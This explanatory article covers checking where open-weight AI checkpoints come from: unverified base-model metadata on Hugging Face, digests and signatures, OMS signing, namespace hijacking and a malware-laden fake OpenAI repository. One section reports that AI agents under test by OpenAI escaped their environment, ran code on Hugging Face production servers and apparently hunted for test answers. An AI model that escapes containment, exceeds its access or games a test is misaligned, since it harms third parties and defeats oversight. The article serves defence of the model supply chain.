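# Verifying where an AI model checkpoint came from: publisher signatures, hardware attestation and declared base models

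## How open models are shared and how their base models are declared

An open-weight AI model is a trained model that its developer releases as files, so that anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it. Many people who publish such models take one released by a company such as Meta, Google or Alibaba, alter it, and upload the result under a new name. Anyone who downloads the result may want to know its provenance, meaning who made the files, from which earlier model, and by what steps. The earlier model's licence terms can carry over to the new one, and so can its flaws, including a backdoor planted in the weights.

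A checkpoint is a set of files. Weights, the numbers that training adjusts, take up most of the space and are stored in large arrays called tensors. A configuration file describes the network's structure, such as its number of layers, and tokenizer files define how to split text into the units that the network processes. A language model with seven billion weights is a download of roughly 15 gigabytes.

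A model hub is a site that hosts checkpoints for download, such as Kaggle or NVIDIA's NGC Catalog. Hugging Face is the largest, and the studies of declared origins discussed below all draw on it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, counted 2,942,466 public models there. Uploaders created about 100,000 of these in 2022 and 1.15 million in 2025. Each model has its own repository, which is a folder with a version history. The repository's name joins the account name to the model name, as in `mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1`. The account may belong to the model's maker or to anyone else, who can upload a copy of a famous checkpoint in the same way the maker uploaded the original.

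### Four ways to make one model from another

A derived model is a checkpoint made from the weights of another checkpoint, called the base model. Under the annotation instructions in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a model is derived if its maker trained, quantized or merged another model's weights, but not if the maker only reused its architecture or code. By that test, distillation is not derivation either, because the new model learns from the old model's outputs without taking its weights.

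Hugging Face records four relations between a derived model and its base:

- A fine-tune continues the training on new data, which shifts the base model's weights, often only slightly.
- An adapter leaves the base weights alone and adds a small set of new ones, which the uploader can publish without the base.
- A merge computes new weights from those of two or more models, in the simplest case as a weighted average.
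- A quantized model keeps the base weights but rounds each to fewer bits, so that the file shrinks and runs on smaller hardware.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, collected the declared relations of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face on 25 June 2025. Fine-tunes and adapters, which they grouped together, made up 79% of derived models, quantized models 19% and merges 2%. A model can also be several steps removed from its base models. For example, one person can merge two fine-tunes, another can quantize the merge, and a third can train an adapter on the quantized model. The longest declared chain had 40 steps.

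None of the four labels covers converting a model from one file format to another, so uploaders either leave converted copies untagged or give them a label that does not fit.

### The base_model field

The record of a model's parentage is a line of text in its model card. A model card is the README file of the repository, and at its top is a block of structured metadata. As Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains, the uploader of a derived model can put the base there by name:

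`base_model: HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta`

The uploader of a merged model lists the names of its base models. The hub displays the declared base on the model's page and lets visitors search for all models derived from a given one. It infers which of the four relations applies, unless the uploader sets it in a second field.

Hugging Face builds its family trees entirely from these lines. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the tags to reconstruct the families among 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One of their examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model with 146 recorded descendants across five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantized versions.

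The uploader does not always type the base-model line. Many software libraries write metadata into the card automatically when they upload a model, and Laufer and colleagues found wording such as "automatically generated" in about 30% of derived models. Outsiders can also propose the line. In *add base model metadata*, davanstrien, a Hugging Face employee, did this for one repository so that the links between models would show, and a maintainer merged the change. In each case the line is still an uploader declaration, a statement with no proof attached, because the account that controls the repository decides what it contains.

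Hugging Face does not require a model card for publishing, according to its *Building a model card*. A repository with empty metadata can stay online with a warning at the top of its page. Uploaders can check a card against Hugging Face's validation rules, according to its *Hub Python Library documentation*. But *Model Cards* describes no step that tests whether a base_model entry is true, such as comparing the uploaded weights with those of the named model or getting confirmation from that model's owner. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, July 2026) describes the field as "optional and unverified".

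Older data show some of the faulty declarations that used to be accepted. For *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) downloaded the metadata of 760,460 models in July 2024. In 675 cases the metadata listed a model as its own base, an error that even a simple automatic check would catch. Another 310 models had the same base listed at least twice, in one case 64 times. The researchers could not match 2,501 declarations to any model they knew of, perhaps because the base had disappeared or gone private, or because its name was mistyped.

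### Missing declarations

Three studies counted how many models on the hub have a declared base model. Stalnaker and colleagues and Chen and colleagues counted them while mapping the hub's supply chain. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) counted them as part of a licence audit in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*.

| Study | Date of the data | Models | Models that declare a base | Share |
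|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues | July 2024 | 760,460 | 117,245 | 15.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | June 2025 | 1,817,398 | 540,838 | 29.8% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | August 2025 | 1,922,385 | 568,496 | 29.6% |

The share roughly doubled in a year. Automatic metadata may account for part of that, though none of the three studies tested the idea.

A model trained from scratch has no base to declare, so the remaining 70% is not a failure rate. The hub also holds many class exercises. More than 5,600 repositories in the 2024 data shared the name `ppo-LunarLander-v2`, and Stalnaker and colleagues suspected that many of them were toy models. Counting the missing declarations would require working out which models with no declared base are derived from another model.

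Figures on model cards don't establish how many models declare a base model either, and they conflict. Laufer and colleagues found a card on 67% of models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% have none. The two may have counted different things as a card (the shortest that Laufer and colleagues accepted has 11 characters). Bin Adil and Aamir cite the 60% figure as the share of models that document no parentage, which changes its meaning because a card can exist without naming a base model.

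Chen and colleagues manually looked up the origins of 378 models, drawn at random from the most-downloaded 10% of text-generation models on Hugging Face (24,686 models). Two of the researchers checked each model independently, using developers' websites, code repositories and their own knowledge, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.921 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

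Of the 378 models, 201 declared no base. The reviewers concluded that 79 of those were derived all the same. Set against the 172 models with a correct declaration, this gives

recall = 172 / (172 + 79) = 68.5%

so close to a third of the derived models in the sample had no recorded parent. Carelessness explains some of it, even at large companies: Google's own `gemma-2b-it` carried no link to the model it came from. These are also the most popular models on the site, the ones with the most readers to complain about a gap. Obscure uploads may well be worse, though the study did not look at them.

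Longer lineages are more likely to have gaps. If each link had a 68.5% chance of being on record, independently of the others, a three-link lineage would be complete about a third of the time.

### False declarations

The same sample offers the best available figure on accuracy. The reviewers judged the declared base to be wrong for 5 of the 177 models that named one, a precision of 97.2%. With so few errors, the true error rate among popular text models could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Still, uploaders who name a base mostly seem to do so correctly.

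That is reassuring about honest mistakes but much less so about deception, because the reviewers judged each declaration from documentation and did not examine weights. An uploader who named the wrong base in the card and repeated the claim on a project website could have passed. The errors they caught look innocent. All five concerned entries marked as fine-tunes. In the example that Chen and colleagues describe, `mlx-community/Qwen3-0.6B`, the uploader correctly named Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B as the parent but labelled a format conversion as a fine-tune.

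Nobody appears to have measured, across a whole hub, how often the declared base differs from the model whose weights the uploader used. Large surveys, such as that of Laufer and colleagues, build their trees from the declared tags without checking them. Some research on detecting lineage also relies on the tags. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for telling parent from child on 176 language-model checkpoints and treated the publicly declared metadata as correct. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is meant to audit the tags, so they relied instead on documentation from the organisations that made the models, which limited their benchmark to 15 models.

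False accounts of a model's origin do occur. In June 2024, outsiders showed that a project called Llama3-V was substantially a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. But such cases come to light only when somebody becomes suspicious and compares the weights, so they can't be used to estimate how common false accounts are.

Missing and false base-model declarations call for different responses from a buyer or auditor. Better habits and software can reduce the number of missing declarations, but they will not stop an uploader from deliberately misstating where a model came from. To guard against that, readers of the model card need evidence that the uploader cannot produce just by typing it in.

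### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

The basic tools for such evidence are much older than open-weight models. A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length output, called a digest, from a file of any length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same digest, and any change to the input gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Two files with the same SHA-256 digest are in practice the same file, since no known method can construct a second file to match a given digest.

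A downloader can't tell from a digest alone who computed it, but a digital signature provides that information. The signer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a given digest, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

Suppose a laboratory releases a checkpoint, and that its digest is the number 2 (a real one would be enormous). The laboratory uses RSA, one of several signature schemes. Its public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign, it raises the digest to the power of the private key and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

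2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29

The signature is 29, and the laboratory publishes it with the checkpoint. Someone who finds the files on an unfamiliar account computes their digest and gets 2. Then they raise the signature to the public power:

29³ = 24,389, which leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 33

The numbers match, so these are the files that the laboratory signed, no matter who uploaded this copy. If someone had altered the weights, the digest would have been different, say 5, and the check would have failed. The forger would need the private key, 7, to sign the altered files. That key is easy to work out here because anybody can see that 33 is 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. Real schemes also scramble and pad the digest before signing it.

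The downloader still has to know that 33 and 3 really belong to the laboratory. If they copied the public key from the same page as the files, an impostor could have supplied both, together with a valid signature. A second organisation might vouch for the key by signing a statement about it, but then the downloader needs that organisation's key, which raises the same problem. The chain ends at something the verifier accepts without further proof, called the root of trust. This can be a key that came by a separate route, an organisation whose word they take, or a chip with a key built into it. Every conclusion that follows is only as reliable as the root, and different verifiers can reasonably choose different ones.

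A valid signature also does not make a statement true. The laboratory could copy a model and describe it as "trained from scratch" in a signed file. The signature would prove who made the false claim, which helps with accountability.

### Names and digests

A base_model entry contains a name, and a name on a hub refers to whatever is currently stored under it. Stalnaker and colleagues found 596 models whose names had changed since others referred to them, because either the owner's account or the model itself was renamed. Hugging Face redirects visitors from old names to new ones, but the researchers could not tell how long the redirects last or what happens if someone else takes over an abandoned name. In 16,477 cases, a declaration gave the model's name without its owner. An entry that reads only "roberta-base" presumably means Facebook's well-known model, but 39 other models on the site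 had the same name.

Base models also get deleted. Over 17 weeks in 2025, Chen and colleagues saw an average of 127 deleted each week, which left 528 downstream models untraceable each time.

The least visible change happens when a model's files change but its name stays the same. Over the same 17 weeks, 145,445 models received at least one update whose title suggested a substantive change. Of these, 13,666 were base models for others, more than a quarter of all the base models in the study. Only 1,899 repositories used the model card's field for pointing to a newer version. The documented format for base_model takes a model's name but no version, so even when an uploader names the right base, a reader who follows the link a month later may download different weights from the ones the uploader started with.

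Permanent identifiers would solve only part of this problem. Hugging Face already gives every model an internal ID that survives renaming, though Stalnaker and colleagues saw no uploader use one to refer to a base model. Even with this ID, the repository's owner can still replace its contents.

A digest always identifies the same bytes, no matter who hosts the file or what they call it. But any change to the bytes changes the digest, so if somebody converts a checkpoint to another format or rounds its weights, the new files have new digests that don't show the two versions are related. An uploader who put the base model's digest in the model card would identify exactly which files they meant, but readers would still have to trust the uploader's claim that the new model was made from them.

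## Decide what has to be proved about a checkpoint

How much proof a reader needs beyond a digest depends on what they plan to do with the checkpoint. People talk about "provenance" as if it were one thing, but the word covers at least five questions, and evidence that answers one of them may be useless for the next:

1. Are these the same bytes that the publisher released?
2. Who released them?
3. Which model did the maker start from?
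4. How did the maker change it?
5. Is the checkpoint free of any link to a particular named model?

A hospital that has tested a release and wants to install it on forty more machines mostly needs to answer question 1. A lawyer checking licence terms needs to answer question 3. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, everyone running a derived model needs to answer question 3 and then question 4, because heavy retraining might have weakened the backdoor, while a format conversion would have left it intact.

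Question 5 requires a fuller answer than question 3, although it resembles the same question in reverse. Someone who merges two models and names only one has truthfully answered "which model did you start from?", but that answer doesn't help a buyer who has banned the other model.

### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project with contributors from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic, among others. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published that September, sorts signed claims about a model into three kinds:

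- An integrity claim ties the model to a digest. Its form is "model X has been generated with this digest, as attested by identity A".
- A provenance claim gives the model's history: identity A states that process P, run on inputs I, produced model X.
- A property claim covers everything else. Identity A states that model X has some property, such as a certain score on a benchmark.

In supply-chain tools, an "attestation" is a signed claim like this. Chip makers use the same word for reports that hardware signs, so "signed statement" is less ambiguous.

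In an integrity claim, the digest answers question 1 and the identity answers question 2. A provenance claim covers questions 3 and 4, since the base model is one of the inputs and the fine-tuning or merging is the process. Only a property claim can cover question 5, with "has no link to model Y" as the property. The fit is awkward because anyone who has the checkpoint and the benchmark can rerun a test to check a score, but there is no equivalent test for "we never used model Y".

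All three forms end with the identity of whoever makes the claim, and CoSAI recommends building the whole system around that party, an approach it calls the claimant model. The producer signs a claim. The consumer decides whether to trust that producer, then checks the signature, and only then believes the content. If the claim later turns out to be false, the consumer trusts the producer less.

Suppose a startup signs a statement that it made its model by fine-tuning `mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1`, and includes the digest of the exact files it used. A bank that wants the model checks the signature and finds it valid. The bank now knows that the startup made this claim and that nobody has edited it since. To judge whether the claim is true, the bank has to rely on its contract with the startup, the startup's record, or an audit. If someone shows a year later that the weights came from a different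 model, the bank has a signed false statement that the startup can't disown. This is better than a line in a README file, which the uploader can quietly rewrite.

The arrangement takes few resources, and CoSAI likes it partly because consumers can respond to a compromise by changing whom they trust. But it depends heavily on reputation. A producer with customers and a good name could lose both by signing a false claim, while someone who can open a free account under a new name has very little to lose. The claimant model should therefore work much better for established publishers than for pseudonymous uploaders, and a model hub has many of both.

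CoSAI suggests that producers sign a checkpoint both at the end of training and at publication, because an insider could alter the weights in between. A signature made only at publication covers the released weights, which might not be the ones that training produced.

CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing. At the first, a signature binds a model's bytes to the identity of its creator. At the second, the signed record of a derived model refers to the record of its base model. At the third, signed statements describe the development process in a structured form that software can check against an organisation's rules, for example to reject any model trained on data from a banned source. In September 2025 the tools were still at the first level. The software library for OMS, an open format for signing all the files of a checkpoint together, could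 sign a model, but signed provenance statements were planned for later releases.

CoSAI accepts that no signature guarantees that a model performs well, treats people fairly or resists attack. A publisher can sign a terrible model.

### Whether the bytes are the ones released

In July 2026 many people had reason to ask question 1 at once. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment on 9 July and were inside Hugging Face's production systems by 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. On 21 July OpenAI first publicly admitted that its models were responsible, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

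Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted apps. It also said that the company's own published packages and container images were "verified clean".

Those two phrases differ in strength. Hugging Face could check its own software against expected digests, and the published packages and images matched, according to the summary of its fuller report of 27 July in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). For the public models, its first statement said only that investigators had found no sign of a change. In a firmer passage from the fuller report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the test they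 were trying to pass, and that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

Outsiders could do little to check this. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, but the published account is its own, and noze listed independent forensic confirmation as "still open". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the best-known outside inquiry, examined what the agents did and why. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for it, and their work cannot replace an audit of the files on Hugging Face.

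*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls Hugging Face's conclusions "bounded findings". The company found no unauthorised change that shipped through its software supply chain, but the agents did obtain write permissions, and the finding does not show how much they could have changed.

Hugging Face is probably right about the models. The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to a test, and altering somebody's model weights would not have helped them. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's report, told Forlini that the agents sent all their destructive commands to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates them. But if an intruder had wanted to plant a backdoor, the public would still have had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation of itself.

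With a publisher-signed hash, downloaders can check their own copies without seeing any of Hugging Face's logs. A digest that someone saved before 9 July would let that person do the same. A digest displayed on the hub's pages is weaker evidence after a break-in, because an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace its digest.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised hub altering a model is true only for downloaders who require a signature. An intruder who can't forge a signature can still delete it, and a downloader who accepts unsigned files gets no protection.

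### Who released them

A digest that matches a saved one does not answer question 2, because the saved digest may have been computed from the wrong bytes. Nesbitt (2026) makes this point about software packages in *Signing is for the bad days*.

On a model hub, most people identify the publisher by the account name. Stalnaker and colleagues could not tell what happens when a stranger takes over an abandoned name on Hugging Face. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 threat-research team, has since explained that after someone deletes an account, anyone can register its name and upload different files under the old model's full name. Software that fetches the model by name will then download the new files.

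This can happen in two ways, and the second is worse because users see no interruption. If the old owner just deleted the account, the model disappears and its users see errors until somebody claims the name, so they at least have a chance to notice. If the old owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face's redirect from the old name keeps everything working. Once a stranger registers the old name, the stranger's files take priority over the redirect.

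Saraf and Balassiano tried it on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found models whose owners' accounts no longer existed, claimed one of the account names, and uploaded a model that gave them access to the environment where it ran. They removed the harmful part afterwards. On Vertex AI, a green tick beside a model meant only that Google had verified that the model could run on the service, but it could easily be taken to mean more. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim, and several models with such names on Kaggle.

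The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners are gone and blocks their deployment. But in September 2025 the researchers wrote that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone. Their first recommendation was to pin downloads to an exact version of the repository. A stranger's new repository should not contain that version, so the download would fail instead of delivering the wrong files. Pinning helps people who picked a genuine version.

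A signature check would also catch the switch, because the stranger has the old name but not the old private key. This assumes the key does not depend on an account or web domain that could also lapse and change hands.

An impostor can also choose a similar name rather than take over an existing one. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks Hugging Face was also hosting `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, whose model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to the genuine documentation. Windows users who followed its instructions installed malware that stole their passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the malware on 7 May, published its analysis in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*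 (2026), and Hugging Face took the repository down.

By then it had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* gives the same download figure, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* puts it at over 240,000, but both rely on HiddenLayer's analysis. HiddenLayer thought the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fitted one of two automatic-looking patterns. The number of real people who downloaded it is unknown and may be far smaller. A high download count is poor evidence that a repository is genuine, because whoever runs a fake may be able to generate the downloads.

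Question 1 would not have helped here. Visitors to the fake repository received exactly the files that its owner had released, so every digest would have matched. The owner could also have signed the files with a valid signature. A check would have failed only for a downloader who expected OpenAI to be the publisher and looked for a signature from OpenAI's key. A rule such as "accept only signed models" is therefore nearly useless unless it also lists whose signatures count.

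The harmful file in this case was a small script in the repository, separate from the model's weights. A signature that covered only the weights would still have been valid with the script present.

### Which model they started from, and what they changed

In March 2026 Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, launched a coding model, Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reported that the launch materials presented it as a new model from Cursor and named no outside base. OnMSFT reported that a user on X then pointed to code that appeared to identify the underlying model as Kimi. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

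Cursor's executives confirmed it. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss". Moonshot's Kimi account backed Cursor's explanation and said the model had reached Cursor through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. So Cursor failed to disclose the model it had used, but by both companies' account it had permission to use it.

Neither integrity claims nor publisher signatures would have made a difference. If Cursor had signed every file of Composer 2, its customers would have learned, correctly, that the model came from Cursor, but they would still have lacked a provenance claim. The claimant model doesn't help when the claimant says nothing, because there is nothing to verify and no falsehood to punish later. A buyer who cares about question 3 has to demand a signed statement of the base model and treat its absence as a failed check.

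Once Cursor had named the base, outsiders had fairly good evidence on question 3, since the base model's developer agreed. The evidence on question 4 is weaker. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). OnMSFT describes him as referring to computing power. A share of computing power is a poor measure of how far a model has moved from its parent, because a long training run can leave many weights almost unchanged.

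Cursor later explained in a paper that it took Kimi's open weights, continued pretraining on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) in a simulated version of its coding environment. It followed the same recipe for its next model, Composer 2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists that model's additional training data as undisclosed. Cursor offers Composer 2.5 through its own editor, so customers have no weights to compare with Kimi's. For question 4, they have to rely on Cursor's account, which may well be accurate.

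### Whether a link to a named model is absent

In March 2026, a customer whose employer forbids models of Chinese origin could easily have concluded from the launch materials that Composer 2 was acceptable. Cursor had not denied that the model was linked to Kimi, but it had not hinted at a link either. A signed list of inputs would have been better but still not enough, because a list can be accurate and still incomplete, and completeness is much harder to prove.

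Such a customer also has to decide what counts as a link. Shared weights clearly do, but distillation (learning from another model's outputs) is less clear. *Economies of Open Intelligence* does not count it as derivation, whereas CoSAI lists it alongside fine-tuning and quantization as a way of deriving one model from another. Distillation matters if a licence restricts training on a model's outputs, but a customer worried only about copied weights could ignore it. The customer needs to specify in the rule which definition applies, because otherwise the supplier will choose the more convenient one.

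The table lists the mechanisms that could answer each question. To answer any of the first four, the verifier still has to accept some root of trust.

| Question | Kind of claim | Mechanism that could answer it | Case above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these the bytes that the publisher released? | Integrity (the digest) | Recomputed digests of all files, compared with a publisher-signed manifest | Hugging Face breach |
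| Who released them? | Integrity (the identity) | A signature that verifies with a key the downloader already ties to the expected publisher | Namespace reuse; fake OpenAI repository |
| Which model did the maker start from? | Provenance (the inputs) | A signed statement containing the base model's digest, or hardware attestation of the training run; comparison of weights if there is no record | Composer 2 |
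| How did the maker change it? | Provenance (the process) | A signed record of each step, or hardware attestation of the software that ran | Composer 2 |
| Is it free of any link to a named model? | Property | Partial evidence only: a complete attested record of training from random starting weights, or a comparison of weights that finds no match | A customer who must avoid Kimi |

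## Hash and sign a checkpoint

To let downloaders check a release, a publisher has to give them a signed list of its files. Signing the list takes a fraction of a second. Most of the effort goes into deciding what the list covers and hashing many gigabytes of weights.

OMS came out of a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops security tools for open-source software. The group released version 1.0 of model-signing, a free library and command-line tool, in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format under its current name that June. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the command for checking the signature file that comes with its Granite models.

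Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 8 billion parameters (another word for weights) and stores each in 2 bytes:

8,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 16 GB

It saves the weights in four files of 4 GB each, in a folder named `example-8b`. The folder also holds a configuration file, a tokenizer file and an index that records which tensor is in which file, so there are seven files in all. One command signs them:

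`model_signing sign key example-8b --private_key key.priv`

### From seven files to one digest

The tool first lists the files in the folder. By default it leaves out only those that belong to git, the version-control software that hubs use, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. (Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains the library.) The publisher can exclude other files too, and the example in the documentation excludes `README.md`, which is the model card. This lets the publisher correct a typo in the card without signing again. But the card also contains the base_model line. If the signature doesn't cover it, anyone who re-uploads the checkpoint can change the declared base and the signature will still verify.

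Next, the tool computes a digest of each file, using SHA-256 unless the publisher picks another hash function. It can instead split large files into shards of a fixed size, hash each shard, and list it by file name and start and end positions. The standard shard size was about 1 MB until *change default shard size to 1GB* (spencerschrock, 2025) raised it to 1 GB, and reported that larger shards made hashing between 5% and 87% faster and the list 99.9% shorter. The 16 GB of weights here need 16 entries instead of 16,000.

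The list of names and digests is the manifest. The same list written in a different order or with different spacing would have a different digest, so the tool puts the manifest into a canonical form, with fixed rules for order and layout.

Finally, the tool hashes the digests together, in order, to get a single root digest for the whole checkpoint. The root digest has 64 characters whether the checkpoint is 16 GB or 1 TB. CoSAI suggests using it to refer to a model in other supply-chain documents.

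However, the root digest depends on the settings as well as the files. Hashing the example file by file gives a manifest with seven digests. Hashing it in 1 GB shards gives 19 digests and a different root digest, even though the files are the same. Leaving out a README also changes the root digest. Anyone who cites a root digest should therefore say how they computed it.

### From the digest to a signature file

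OMS puts the manifest inside three existing formats, each of which adds something that the verifier's software needs.

The innermost is an in-toto statement. In-toto is a framework for recording how people made a piece of software, and its statements are a standard way to write down a claim about a file. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which identifies the thing that the claim is about by its digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim. A further field gives the type of predicate, so that software knows how to read it. For the example, the statement looks roughly like this, with invented digests cut to six characters:

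```
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-8b", "digest": { "sha256": "c41e70..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "resources": [
      { "name": "config.json", "digest": "3fa1d2..." },
      { "name": "model-00001-of-00004.safetensors", "digest": "9c07be..." },
      ...
      { "name": "tokenizer.json", "digest": "71d3f9..." }
    ]
  }
}
```

The subject is the root digest, as ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, describes it, and the predicate holds the full manifest. An earlier version listed every shard as a subject of its own. Maruseac, in *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, warned of a weakness in that arrangement. Some general-purpose tools take one file at a time and only ask whether its digest is on the list. Such a tool would not notice if somebody had deleted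 a file, swapped the names of two files or put two shards in the wrong order, because every remaining piece would still be on the list. With a single root digest as the subject, a tool has to hash the whole checkpoint to find a match. (The project's README for version 1.1.1 still describes the subjects as a list of files, which may confuse anyone writing their own verifier.)

The statement then goes into a Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE), a small file format that keeps a signed message and its signature together. Software often rearranges JSON text like the statement above when it reads and saves it, and even an extra space would make the signature fail. DSSE avoids this by storing the exact bytes that the publisher signed. The signature also covers a label for the message type, so nobody can pass the signed bytes off as another kind of document.

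The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds what the verifier needs to check the signature. This is a public key or a chain of certificates, plus a transparency log entry if the publisher signed through Sigstore (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, 2025). The downloader has to establish separately who owns the key.

The tool saves the bundle as a separate file, `model.sig` by default. CoSAI prefers a separate signature to one stored inside the model because developers keep inventing file formats for weights, and each format would need its own way to store a signature.

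There is no settled convention for several parties signing the same checkpoint. ralphbean proposes one shared file, `model.sigstore.jsonl`, to which the hub, a company's security team and anybody else can append their own signed statements. The publisher's signature must not cover that file, or the first addition would invalidate the signature. Likewise, if the publisher signs the model together with other signed documents, such as a list of software components, a company that later drops one of those documents has to drop the publisher's signature too.

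### One changed byte

Suppose somebody changes a single byte in the third weights file after the laboratory has signed. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), verification has two steps. The tool first checks the signature on the statement, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed manifest. For the altered checkpoint, it would find this:

| Item | Digest in the signed statement | Digest computed from the files | Match |
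|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 3fa1d2... | 3fa1d2... | yes |
| `model-00001-of-00004.safetensors` | 9c07be... | 9c07be... | yes |
| `model-00002-of-00004.safetensors` | e25a16... | e25a16... | yes |
| `model-00003-of-00004.safetensors` | 5e88b0... | d17c94... | **no** |
| `model-00004-of-00004.safetensors` | b6024f... | b6024f... | yes |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 40fc83... | 40fc83... | yes |
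| `tokenizer.json` | 71d3f9... | 71d3f9... | yes |
| Root digest | c41e70... | 08ab5f... | **no** |

The signature check passes because the statement has not changed. The comparison fails and shows where the damage is. If the laboratory had hashed in shards, the tool could have narrowed the change to one gigabyte.

The attacker could try to hide the change by writing the new digests into the statement. The digest comparison would then succeed, but the signature check would fail because the laboratory signed the original statement. To pass both checks, the attacker has to sign the new statement with their own key, which works only if the downloader doesn't check whose key it is.

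### Why one signature covers all the files

Signing only the weights, which make up nearly all of the 16 GB, would be simpler but would leave out other files that affect the model's behaviour. The tokenizer assigns a number to each piece of text, and the weights are useful only with the numbering used in training. If someone swaps the entries for "safe" and "unsafe" in `tokenizer.json`, the model will treat each word as the other, even though the weights are unchanged. The files that come with a tokenizer often include a template that formats conversations, and a tampered template can add instructions to every prompt. A wrong value in the configuration file can degrade the output without causing an error, and some configuration files cause the loading software to run Python code from the repository.

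Signing each file separately would cover all of these, but Red Hat objects that users could then mix signed files that were never meant to go together. For example, if version 1 of a model had a faulty template that the publisher corrected in version 2, an attacker could put the old template next to the new weights, and every file would still carry a genuine signature from the publisher. A signature over the whole manifest authenticates the files as a set.

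The publisher could also pack everything into one archive and sign that, which is how many projects distribute operating systems. Red Hat rightly objects that a small correction to one file would then force the publisher to sign and distribute the whole archive again, and that someone who needs only part of a model would have to download all of it. Its argument that checking a large archive means loading all of it into memory is weaker, because a hash function can process a file in small pieces, and Sigstore's library reads 1 MB at a time.

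With a manifest, downloaders can check just the files they use. CoSAI considers this especially useful when a repository offers the same model in several formats and the downloader wants only one.

A missing file also counts as a change. In its demonstration, Red Hat signed IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model, verified it, deleted `config.json` and tried again. The tool reported "Signature mismatch", although nobody had altered the signature.

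Added files matter just as much. In the fake OpenAI repository, the malware was in a script beside the weights. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, and recommends strict verification, which fails if the folder contains any file that the publisher did not sign. The tool's `--ignore-unsigned-files` option turns this check off and would let an added script like that one through.

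### How long hashing takes

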